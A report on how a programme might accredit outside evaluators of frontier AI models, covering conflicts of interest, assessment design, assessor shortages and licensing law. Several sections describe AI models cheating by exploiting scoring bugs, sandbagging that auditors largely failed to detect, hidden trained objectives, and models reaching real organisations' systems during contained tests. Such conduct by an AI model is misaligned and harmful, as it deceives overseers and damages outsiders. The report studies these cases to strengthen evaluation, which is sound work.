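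*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the checklist has serious loopholes. The checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not jobs they have just left or are discussing. For example, an evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR does not seem to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers such talks, but a specific question would be harder to overlook. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

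Brundage and colleagues would go further than AEF-1 by requiring a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. They acknowledge that a long wait might exclude too many experts, so they would let recent employees of frontier companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, but not lead an audit.

A team could meet every condition in AEF-1 and still design a bad test, and a certified team could design a good test and then soften its report to keep the client. AEF-1 and the accreditation programme would therefore work better together, and a certifying body could make compliance with AEF-1 part of its code of conduct.

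The AI Evaluator Forum also published a letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September. It soon had more than 100 signatories, including Brundage and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asks developers to choose organisations with "deep relevant technical expertise" but doesn't explain how anyone would verify it. It gives more detail on protecting evaluators. It asks that they be able to speak directly to the company's board, have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and keep their funding after an unflattering report.

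Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes difficulties that even a skilled evaluator would face. The same input can produce different outputs, so one test proves little, and a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Evaluators often can't see how a model reached its answer, and the methods they can use depend on the access they are given. Assessors would therefore need to know what access a candidate had before criticising a missing test, because the developer may have made that test impossible.

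David Manheim and co-authors argued in 2025 for a standing board to develop and update AI audit standards, because they thought a growing number of inconsistent standards could do more harm than good. The same concern applies to the competing certificates for AI auditors. Such a board could give assessors in every specialism a current standard to apply.

### Whether anyone has started the programme

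The accreditation programme does not appear to have started. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists was still proposing a single body to accredit evaluators. The letter Brundage signed that month mentioned AEF-1 as an example of the standards evaluators needed but did not refer to an accreditation programme.

Work on access and legislation has progressed further. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a pilot of one way to give auditors access to non-public information. AVERI also endorsed the Illinois audit law, which covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and will require them to publish summaries of their audits. The programme has about a year to recruit assessors, agree on a standard and judge its first candidates if it is to certify auditors before that law takes effect in January 2028.

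## What assessors would have to judge in an evaluator's work

Suppose an evaluator applies for the endorsement in capability evaluation that Brundage and colleagues suggest, and her main evidence is a single project. She spent six weeks testing whether a new model could break into a small company's network without human help. She built a simulated network, hid a file in it and told the model to retrieve the file. In 300 runs the model never crossed the network, but in 12 of them it got the file by exploiting a bug in her scoring software. She reported to the developer that the model could not carry out such an attack.

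Two assessors now have her files and will interview her, as in the British cyber security scheme. They should worry most about a wrong "no" from her, because the developer may rely on it to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

### What the portfolio should contain

| What assessors judge | What the candidate could submit | What they might ask her |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the test measures what it claims to | A plan, written before the results, that links each task to a step in a real attack | Which part of a real attack does your simulation leave out? |
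| Effort to bring out the model's ability | Records of prompts, tools and time allowed, and of how the scores changed | Why did you stop when you did? |
| Statistics | The number of runs, the margins of error, the analysis code and any results she left out | How many failures would you need before you wrote "cannot"? |
| Checks for cheating and deliberate underperformance | Her scoring rules and the transcripts she read | What would have convinced you that the model was holding back? |
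| Containment | Network checks, monitoring logs and a plan for stopping the test | Who confirmed that the model could not reach the internet, and how? |
| Honesty about limits | The final report and the draft that the developer saw | What should a reader not conclude from this? |

An anecdote can't support this candidate's claim that the model is unable to do a task, although one success would be enough to show that it can. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming by AI models because they relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Researchers who run such tests replied that the tests show what a model can do in particular circumstances. That defence wouldn't support her claim about what a model can't do. She needs controls, such as a human expert who completes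 the task, which proves that it is possible, and an older model whose ability is already known.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that a developer may know the test questions in advance. They cite FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, because OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers. Advance knowledge usually raises a score, so it matters less when the finding is that the model failed. Assessors would have to judge how much each weakness in an evaluation affects its conclusion, which a fixed marking scheme does badly.

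Experts have not agreed on how hard an evaluator must try to bring out a model's ability. Better prompts, extra tools or more time might have got this model across the network. Assessors could check whether its results were still improving when she stopped. They would also need to know how long the developer gave her. Irregular, a firm that tests models for hacking ability, gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. An evaluator on that schedule has little time to try a second approach.

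The statistics are easier to judge. If a model fails all 20 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 straight failures, the upper limit is about 1%. These limits apply only to the conditions the evaluator tested. Anka Reuel told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds many more sources of variation. An evaluator of agents may therefore need to vary the conditions as well as repeat the runs.

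### Cheating and METR's three results

It is harder to decide how to count the 12 runs in which the model exploited the scoring software. METR (2026) had the same difficulty on a larger scale when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

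| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The interval from counting cheating as failure doesn't include the estimate from counting it as success, because the interval reflects chance variation within one method, not the choice between methods.

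METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Based on the long-term trend and scores OpenAI had shared from other tests, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. An assessor might question how much weight OpenAI's figures deserved, but METR disclosed that it had used them.

A candidate should therefore not fail for picking one of the three methods. She should fail for hiding the choice. A standard might read:

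The evaluator defines cheating before seeing the results, reads enough transcripts to find it, and reports whether the conclusion changes when cheating is counted as failure, as success, or excluded from the analysis.

A candidate would meet this standard if she submitted a dated test plan, notes on the transcripts she read (including some from runs that looked ordinary) and all three results. She would not meet it with a single figure whose scoring rule she chose after seeing the scores, or with a report from which she had deleted awkward runs without saying so. Evaluators will often discover a new kind of cheating halfway through. A candidate who then changed her definition of cheating should pass if she recorded the change and rescored the earlier runs.

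The candidate's model succeeded in 0%, 0% or 4% of its runs, depending on which of these three methods is used. The small difference matters because this was a test of hacking, and breaking into the scoring software is arguably the ability she was looking for. Her claim "could not carry out such an attack" may be too strong, and good assessors would ask her why she wrote it.

### Deliberate underperformance

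A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether skilled people could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed some of their ability. A second team, which didn't know which two, classified only one of the five correctly after 160 person-hours. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the other three. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

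Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. These results come from one team's tests of a handful of models that people had built to fool the team, and real cases could be easier or harder.

A certificate can hardly require a skill that the specialists in this exercise lacked. Assessors could still expect a candidate to try the available checks, ask the developer for permission to train the model, and avoid claiming to have ruled out sandbagging. METR similarly warned that if later models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection, and that nobody can settle this by testing before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

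### Containment as a duty to outsiders

Bad containment can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which a model had internet access by mistake and got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic and Irregular, its partner in these evaluations, had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither noticed until the review. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in evaluations that Irregular had built, and engaged METR to investigate them.

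A developer can choose to accept the risk of a poor report. Neither the developer nor the evaluator can accept a risk on behalf of a company that has never heard of the test. Containment should therefore be a professional duty that binds the evaluator whatever the contract says. A standard might read:

> Before each set of runs, the evaluator tests what the model can reach outside the environment and agrees in writing with the developer on what it should be able to reach. Someone monitors the runs and can stop them immediately.

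To pass, the candidate could show a log of blocked connection attempts from inside her simulated network, a setup document signed by both sides, and a record of who monitored the runs. Telling the model that it has no internet access would not be enough, because Anthropic's models had been told this. An assurance from the developer or a check from the previous month should fail too. In one Irregular evaluation, the name of an invented company matched a real web domain. Irregular now wants evaluators to recheck their environments before each run, because people keep registering new domains.

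The records would also be useful after the test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises the question of whether an evaluator who discovers a faulty setup three months later could tell a client if the client's tests had used that setup. The evaluator could do so if every test left a record of the version, the configuration and the person who approved it, and assessors could ask for the same record.

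Experts have not settled how much internet access a test should allow. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may be unrealistic. It has called for shared standards and promised a white paper. It also says that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the logs of a hacking test look suspicious even when nothing is wrong. Irregular has a reason to present the incidents as hard to catch, and Anthropic lists fairly ordinary precautions that could have prevented them or made them less likely.

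If such failures are that rare, a clean record is weak evidence that an evaluator is careful. An evaluator who had no incidents but ran no checks should fail, while one who had an incident despite reasonable checks, found it and told the people affected might deserve to pass.

### Whether two assessors would agree

These standards leave a lot to judgement, so the result might depend on who the assessors are. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different assessors reach the same result on the same candidates. Suppose that two assessors each judge 100 portfolios:

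| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor passes | 70 | 10 |
| First assessor fails | 10 | 10 |

The two assessors agree on 80 of the 100 candidates, but half of the people whom the first assessor failed would have passed with the second. Each assessor passes 80% of candidates, so they would agree 68% of the time even if they decided at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 when assessors agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

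Machine-learning researchers have done about as badly when judging papers. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed on 23% of 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Random decisions would have produced 35% disagreement, so the kappa was about 0.34. Both times, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

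When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about the disagreements, the reviewers said in 48% of their responses that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Agreement between the two people who interview a candidate is therefore weak evidence that another pair would agree with them.

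Committees were especially inconsistent about the best papers. One picked 29 NeurIPS papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common. They were no more consistent about ethical concerns. One set of reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, and only three papers were on both lists. Assessors might therefore find it harder to agree on who deserves a title for outstanding evaluators than on who deserves a certificate of basic competence, and they may not notice the same lapses of conduct.

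The comparison may be too pessimistic, because conference reviewers also judge whether a paper is new and important. Assessors would have a published standard and could question the candidate. Cortes and Lawrence also found that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones, at least if later citations are a fair measure. This is encouraging, because a certificate mainly has to keep out poor evaluators. They also warn that decisions can be consistent but wrong.

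Medicine has long used oral examinations and portfolios. Research there generally finds that a doctor who does well on one case may do badly on the next, so a long conversation about one case is a poor guide to overall ability. Covering more cases, with different examiners, tends to help more than adding examiners to the same case. For this candidate, that would mean questions about three or four projects instead of one. Assessors also mark portfolios more consistently when they have trained together on clear criteria.

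A certifying body could measure its own reliability by sending some portfolios to a second pair of assessors without telling either pair. A small scheme would collect results slowly this way, but could get them faster by giving all its assessors the same few sample portfolios each year and comparing their decisions.

### Tests with planted flaws

A practical test with a known answer would depend less on the assessors' opinions. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), describes the best-known example. One team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to exploit known biases in reward models, which developers often use to score a model's answers during training. Other teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. They could test the model's behaviour, examine its internal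 workings or analyse its training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed. An examiner would have to give every candidate the same access, or the result would partly reflect access rather than skill.

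Sandbagging models, which perform below their actual ability, would be a better test for a capability evaluator. Taylor and colleagues could unlock theirs with a password, so they knew what each model could do. An examiner could give the candidate a locked model, ask her to estimate its capability, and compare her estimate with the model's unlocked score.

People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, which was also Sommer's objection to testing forensic examiners on a prepared hard disk. Sheshadri and colleagues have weakened that objection for AI by automating much of the work of making such tests. Their AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models are public, so candidates could look up the answers, but a certifying body could use the same methods to make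 private ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues also replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. It identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only converse with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. Averaged across the tools, its success rate ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how the researchers had trained the model to have the behaviour and conceal it. Two candidates given different models could therefore face exams of very different difficulty. The agent's score would also be a useful comparison, because a candidate who can't beat it has not shown that she adds much to what the agent can do alone.

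Assessors would also have to check the answer key. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. A model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. A candidate who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right. A candidate might also find a real flaw that the examiners didn't plant, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original model's own quirks.

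Examiners should include some models without a planted flaw. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of an automated auditor that did not know which models had hidden quirks. When the researchers directly questioned a model that had not been trained to have a quirk, and didn't let it deny having a goal, the auditor correctly reported no quirk in only 8% of cases. It usually reported a vague goal of keeping users engaged. A human candidate who expects to find something could make the same mistake.

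Taylor and colleagues' scoring rules penalised false alarms. To win outright, the searching team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that each honest one was, with evidence that a referee could follow. A certificate would need a lower pass mark, because that team failed. The certifying body could set it by first giving the test to practising evaluators.

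A good result on the test would not tell assessors everything they need to know. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise on their own in training. Another weakness, common to examinations, is that the examiner sets the problem, so assessors would still need to see the candidate's real work.

### Confidential evidence

Much of evaluators' work is confidential. METR wrote its report on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says that they were checking for confidential information and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It also says that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under similar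 terms.

If the candidate could submit only published reports, assessors might not be able to tell whether she forgot to mention a limitation or the developer removed it. They would need her draft, the developer's comments and the final version. The simplest way to get them is a contract clause like CHECK's. Irregular recommends that evaluators and developers agree in advance how to share transcripts after an incident, and the same agreement could cover sharing with assessors.

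Some developers will refuse to send anything out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies could show very sensitive material to a few members of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive agreement. An assessor could read a candidate's evidence the same way. The developer might reasonably object if the assessor worked for a rival, so the certifying body would need a replacement from the same specialism.

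Documents could also be redacted, but applicants to the British forensic register found this slow, and it could remove the technical details that assessors most need. If the developer refused every arrangement, the candidate could still be tested on a model with a planted flaw, because the certifying body would own the model and could see everything she did. That would be fairer than rejecting her over a contract she probably couldn't change, but the certificate should then state that nobody had examined her client work.

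### When a certificate should expire

Manheim and colleagues think that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. METR's results suggest how quickly an evaluation method can become unreliable. Its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, was 2 hours 42 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, about seven months later, the standard method gave 11.3 hours, but cheating had made the result unreliable. An evaluator certified on the basis of the earlier kind of test might never have had to deal with cheating on that scale.

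An evaluator's skill in statistics and in describing a test's limits honestly should be as useful in three years as it is now, while her knowledge of how models cheat or hide their ability may go out of date within months. A certifying body could therefore repeat the full peer assessment every three years, as often as British penetration testers retake their examination, and set a short test with a new planted flaw every year. The yearly test would take assessors less time because they would already know the answer.

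These intervals are guesses, since there seems to be no research on how quickly evaluators' skills decline. Results from the yearly test would provide some evidence. If nearly all certificate holders passed, the body could set the test less often, and if many failed, three years would be too long between full assessments. The body might also need to set a supplementary test before the next yearly one if a major new method or type of system appeared. Each certificate should state the version of the standard and the kinds of system on which assessors judged the holder, so that clients can see when either is out of date.

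## The small number of people qualified to assess

Reassessing every certificate holder every three years would take many hours from experienced evaluators, who are scarce in frontier AI. Fathom reports that the field runs on reputation and personal networks, so a large company that needs an evaluation calls one of a handful of recognised evaluators. A certifying body would probably call the same people. Many of them have worked with, hired or competed against the candidates they would have to judge.

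### How many people could assess

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), and some of them presumably handle money, hiring or policy. It supplied two employees and a contractor for the outside report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. CNBC also counts Apollo Research and Transluce among the small groups, but no staff figures were found for either. Britain's AI Security Institute is larger and advertised more than 100 technical staff in 2025, though not all of them test models.

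Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. It builds benchmarks for tasks in particular industries. Someone can be very good at building these benchmarks without ever having to contain a model that hacks or check whether a model is hiding its ability.

The developers employ more people with relevant skills. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, made the estimate from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called it too low but gave no figures of their own. Tom's Guide repeats a film's claim that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety, so the count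 evidently depends heavily on the definition.

The 12,500 people in the British AI assurance market are mostly irrelevant here. That market includes companies that check their own AI systems, and the UK government says third-party firms are a relatively small part of it. Those firms also report trouble finding employees with the full range of skills. A person who audits a bank's lending model could help judge a candidate's record-keeping, but probably not the candidate's test for sandbagging.

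If the independent groups and government institutes together employed 240 technical evaluators, and one in four had led a serious evaluation, about 60 people could act as assessors. Both the total and the fraction are guesses. The true number of assessors could easily be 30 or 120, but it is very unlikely to be in the thousands.

Funding for AI evaluation is growing faster than the pool of experienced evaluators. METR said in its *november 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. New recruits will need to be assessed well before they can assess anyone else, so rapid hiring would at first make the shortage of assessors worse.

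The work is also growing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a smart misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests, so checking it just before release is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore calls for evaluators with the same access as employees. If developers agree, senior evaluators who now spend a few days on a finished model could spend months inside one company.

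People also move between evaluators and developers. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start the group that became METR, and Miles Brundage went from OpenAI to AVERI. Tomek Korbak, then at the AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led a well-known 2025 paper on monitoring what AI models think, and both later joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, but they leave many people with conflicts of interest involving a former or future employer.

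### Working hours and conflicts of interest

In a hypothetical scheme, 60 qualified people assess one another, and two assessors spend eight hours each on every candidate. If all 60 apply in one year, the work takes 960 hours, or 16 hours per person. If 600 people apply, each of the 60 has to spend 160 hours, or four working weeks.

An assessor can easily find 16 hours a year, but four weeks (160 hours) is a lot to ask of someone whose time a developer, a regulator and their own employer all want. Spreading the 600 candidates over three years would reduce the load to about 53 hours a year. But eight hours per assessor may be too little to read files from several projects and interview the candidate, and allowing 24 hours would bring the load back to 160 hours a year.

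Suppose a single specialism has eight qualified people. Five work for one organisation, two work for another and one works alone. If all eight apply in the same year, the load still averages 16 hours each. But a candidate from the largest organisation has only three possible assessors outside it. If one of them wrote a paper with her last year and another is trying to hire her, only one of the two assessors the scheme needs is left.

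The table shows how often this would happen if every outside assessor had the same chance of a conflict with a given candidate, independently of the others.

| Candidate's organisation | Possible outside assessors | Chance of finding two if 30% have a conflict | Chance of finding two if 50% have a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 78% | 50% |
| Two people | 6 | 99% | 89% |
| One person | 7 | Over 99% | 94% |

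Conflicts of interest could therefore block half of the largest organisation's candidates even if every assessor had plenty of time. Real conflicts also cluster, because people who have worked together on one project tend to work together on others.

The number of people who can assess a candidate depends on what counts as a conflict of interest. Many academic journals and funders keep recent co-authors from reviewing each other. The accreditation proposal by Brundage and colleagues lists three people from METR, two from Apollo Research and one from Transluce among its authors, so under such a rule that one paper would stop any of the six from assessing another. The certifying body could instead exclude only people who had shared an employer, a client engagement or a small research project with the candidate in the past two years. That would keep more assessors but let some friendly acquaintances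 judge each other.

Developers may also impose conflict-of-interest restrictions. According to Reuters, they worry that embedded evaluators will take secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A developer that insisted on this could also object to letting an assessor embedded at a rival read a candidate's files.

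### Choosing the first assessors

A scheme's founding members can't already hold its certificate, so there has to be some other reason to trust them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that to recognise experts, "we do have to have something to assess them against". Somebody will have to write that standard before anyone has met it, and the people likely to write it are also likely to found the scheme.

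American emergency medicine had this problem around 1980, when few doctors had completed the new specialist training. The American Board of Emergency Medicine therefore accepted 7,000 hours and 60 months of practice in place of the training, but still required these doctors to pass the same examination as everyone else. The board closed this route in 1988. Doctors who had missed the deadline sued in 1990, claiming that the board and some hospitals had restricted the market to raise certified doctors' pay. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2005 without ruling on that claim.

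A body for AI evaluators could copy most of this. It could publish the experience it requires of founders, ask each of them for the records of an evaluation they had led, and test whether they can find a planted flaw that none of them knows about in advance. An outside panel could publish the founders' names, the reasons for choosing them and any conflicts of interest. No organisation should supply more than a third of the founders, even if it employs more than a third of the best candidates.

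The founders' certificates should also expire sooner than others, perhaps after 18 months, and at least one assessor in each renewal should have joined after the scheme opened. These renewals take time when the body has least to spare, and some respected evaluators may refuse to sit a test written by less experienced people. The process also remains somewhat circular, because the founders certified the later assessors, who may be reluctant to fail them.

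### Friends and rivals

An assessor who fails a candidate may be assessed by that candidate a year later, so both can be lenient without ever discussing it. American accountants banned pairs of firms from reviewing each other, but the eight-person specialism couldn't follow that rule. When someone from the largest organisation applies, the person who works alone can fill only one of the two assessor places, so someone from the two-person organisation has to fill the other. The ban would then stop the largest organisation from assessing members of the two-person organisation, who would have only one possible assessor.

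The eight could just manage a narrower ban, under which nobody may assess a person who has assessed them in the past three years, if they have no other conflicts. This would prevent direct exchanges of favours, but two organisations could still go easy on each other's staff. A certifying body could look for that by comparing pass rates between pairs of organisations, but with so few candidates a pattern might take years to appear.

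Evaluators also compete for grants, staff and positions inside AI developers. If certification affects who gets those positions, an assessor has a reason to be harsh on a competitor, and a candidate has a reason to worry about showing a competitor unpublished methods. In accounting, competitors were stricter reviewers, but nobody knows how much of that strictness was justified.

When an assessor competes with the candidate, adding a second assessor who has no stake in the result would help. So would requiring assessors to tie each criticism to the published standard and letting candidates appeal to people outside the specialism. But these safeguards make failing a candidate much more work than passing one, which pushes tired assessors back towards leniency. A body that requires detailed reasons for a fail should require equally detailed reasons for a pass, even though this takes assessors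 more time.

Giving each candidate the right to reject one assessor without explanation, which seems fair and is common in arbitration, would leave few assessors to choose from in a specialism of eight people. If a candidate from the largest organisation used the right, both remaining outsiders would need to be free of conflicts.

### Errors that a whole school shares

Independent assessors can still make the same mistake if they all learned the job from one another. In a 2025 report, the UK's AI Security Institute compared tests for scheming to studies of apes in the 1970s, according to Transformer. Researchers excited by the idea of talking to chimpanzees had read too much into anecdotes about the animals' use of sign language. José Hernández-Orallo, who works on AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that evaluation was "in disarray", mostly because some people were ignoring lessons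 from the past.

The ape studies also show how a field can find its own errors. Herbert Terrace, who had run one of the best-known projects, changed his mind after studying videotapes in which the chimpanzee mostly copied its teachers' signs. He was able to find the error as an insider, but he needed the raw recordings to do it. The criticism of scheming tests likewise came from an institute that evaluates frontier models, which suggests that the field is less uniform than its small size might imply.

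An assessor trained in experimental psychology or statistics would be more likely to ask about a missing control group. They might also demand one when the candidate's access made it impossible, or miss a flaw obvious to anyone used to AI agents. Assessors with different training will probably agree less often. A certifying body that measures its success by agreement between assessors would then be tempted to choose people who think alike, which would increase agreement but make its judgement worse.

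Publishing evaluators' disagreements would take less effort. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. Assessors could use those cases to tell an unusual method from a bad one. Developers would have to accept that some disagreements would be embarrassing.

### Access and the dismissals at OpenAI

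Assessors are usually evaluators themselves, so they depend on developers too. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but also accepts free use of models, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. An assessor who needs a developer's cooperation might hesitate to fail an evaluator the developer likes, or to pass one it has quarrelled with.

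Government evaluators also have this dependence. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute could not verify whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, although OpenAI said its own tests had confirmed that they did.

The certifying body could keep assessors' names from the developers and tell only the candidate, who needs them to check for conflicts, though in a specialism of eight people a developer could often guess who the assessors were. The body could also negotiate access to files for all its assessors, so that no individual had to ask for a favour. A developer could still refuse the body.

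OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the beginning of October 2026 showed how sensitive contact with outside evaluators can be. One of them, Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR had been his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

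Balesni gave a similar account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied this. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

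OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more specific about its reasons.

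The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have good legal reasons not to describe misconduct, but can also use vague rules to get rid of critics. The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied in the same statement that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

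The effect on other employees matters to a certification scheme regardless of who was right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An employee with those fears is unlikely to volunteer as an assessor, or even to confirm which part of an evaluation a candidate did.

thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the trio's request that OpenAI set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. A certifying body should ask for the same before it accepts any developer's staff. The agreement could list the kinds of information that an employee may discuss as an assessor or referee and require the developer to give written reasons if it later alleges a breach. Developers would probably keep the list short, which would limit what their employees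 could contribute.

### When assessors keep people out

Assessors can also gain by failing candidates. If a government lets only certificate holders do the work, each refusal leaves more of it for existing holders. This can influence even honest assessors, because a demanding entry requirement tends to look prudent to someone who has already met it.

Economists have studied this mostly in licensed occupations. In a 2013 study based on a national survey, Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that 29% of American workers had a licence and that licensing was associated with about 18% higher wages. Government certification had a much smaller effect. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing raised prices by 3% to 16%, but only two of the 12 studies it examined found better quality.

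A study of early twentieth-century American midwives did find that licensing reduced deaths among mothers. Midwifery may be a better comparison for frontier evaluation than barbering, because clients could not easily judge a midwife's skill beforehand and a mistake could kill. But licensing presumably helped because its requirements were relevant to safe births. Requirements for AI evaluators rest on much weaker knowledge of what makes an evaluation good.

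American competition law limits self-interested regulators. In the early 2000s, people without dental licences began to offer cheap teeth whitening in North Carolina. Six of the eight members of the state's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and the Federal Trade Commission charged the board with unfair competition.

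The board replied that it was a state agency, and that competition law doesn't apply to a state's own decisions. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not participate in the same market. The dissenting justices objected that states had long put practitioners on such boards, and that the ruling would make it hard to tell how many a board could have before it needed supervision.

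A private body that certified AI evaluators would have no such immunity. This may not be a problem while the certificate is voluntary, because a court would usually ask whether the rules were a reasonable way to show competence. The risk would grow if California required the certificate for covered audits and let practising evaluators decide who received it. The state could supervise their decisions, but an official reviewing the substance of a refusal would need some of the same scarce expertise.

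It would be easier to divide the decisions. A board with a minority of practitioners could set the entry requirements, the fees and the required hours of experience, and practitioners could judge individual candidates against those requirements. The body should also publish its pass rate and let people qualify in more than one way. However, board members who don't do the work may keep a useless requirement because it sounds rigorous, or drop a necessary one because it sounds technical.

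### Where more assessors could come from

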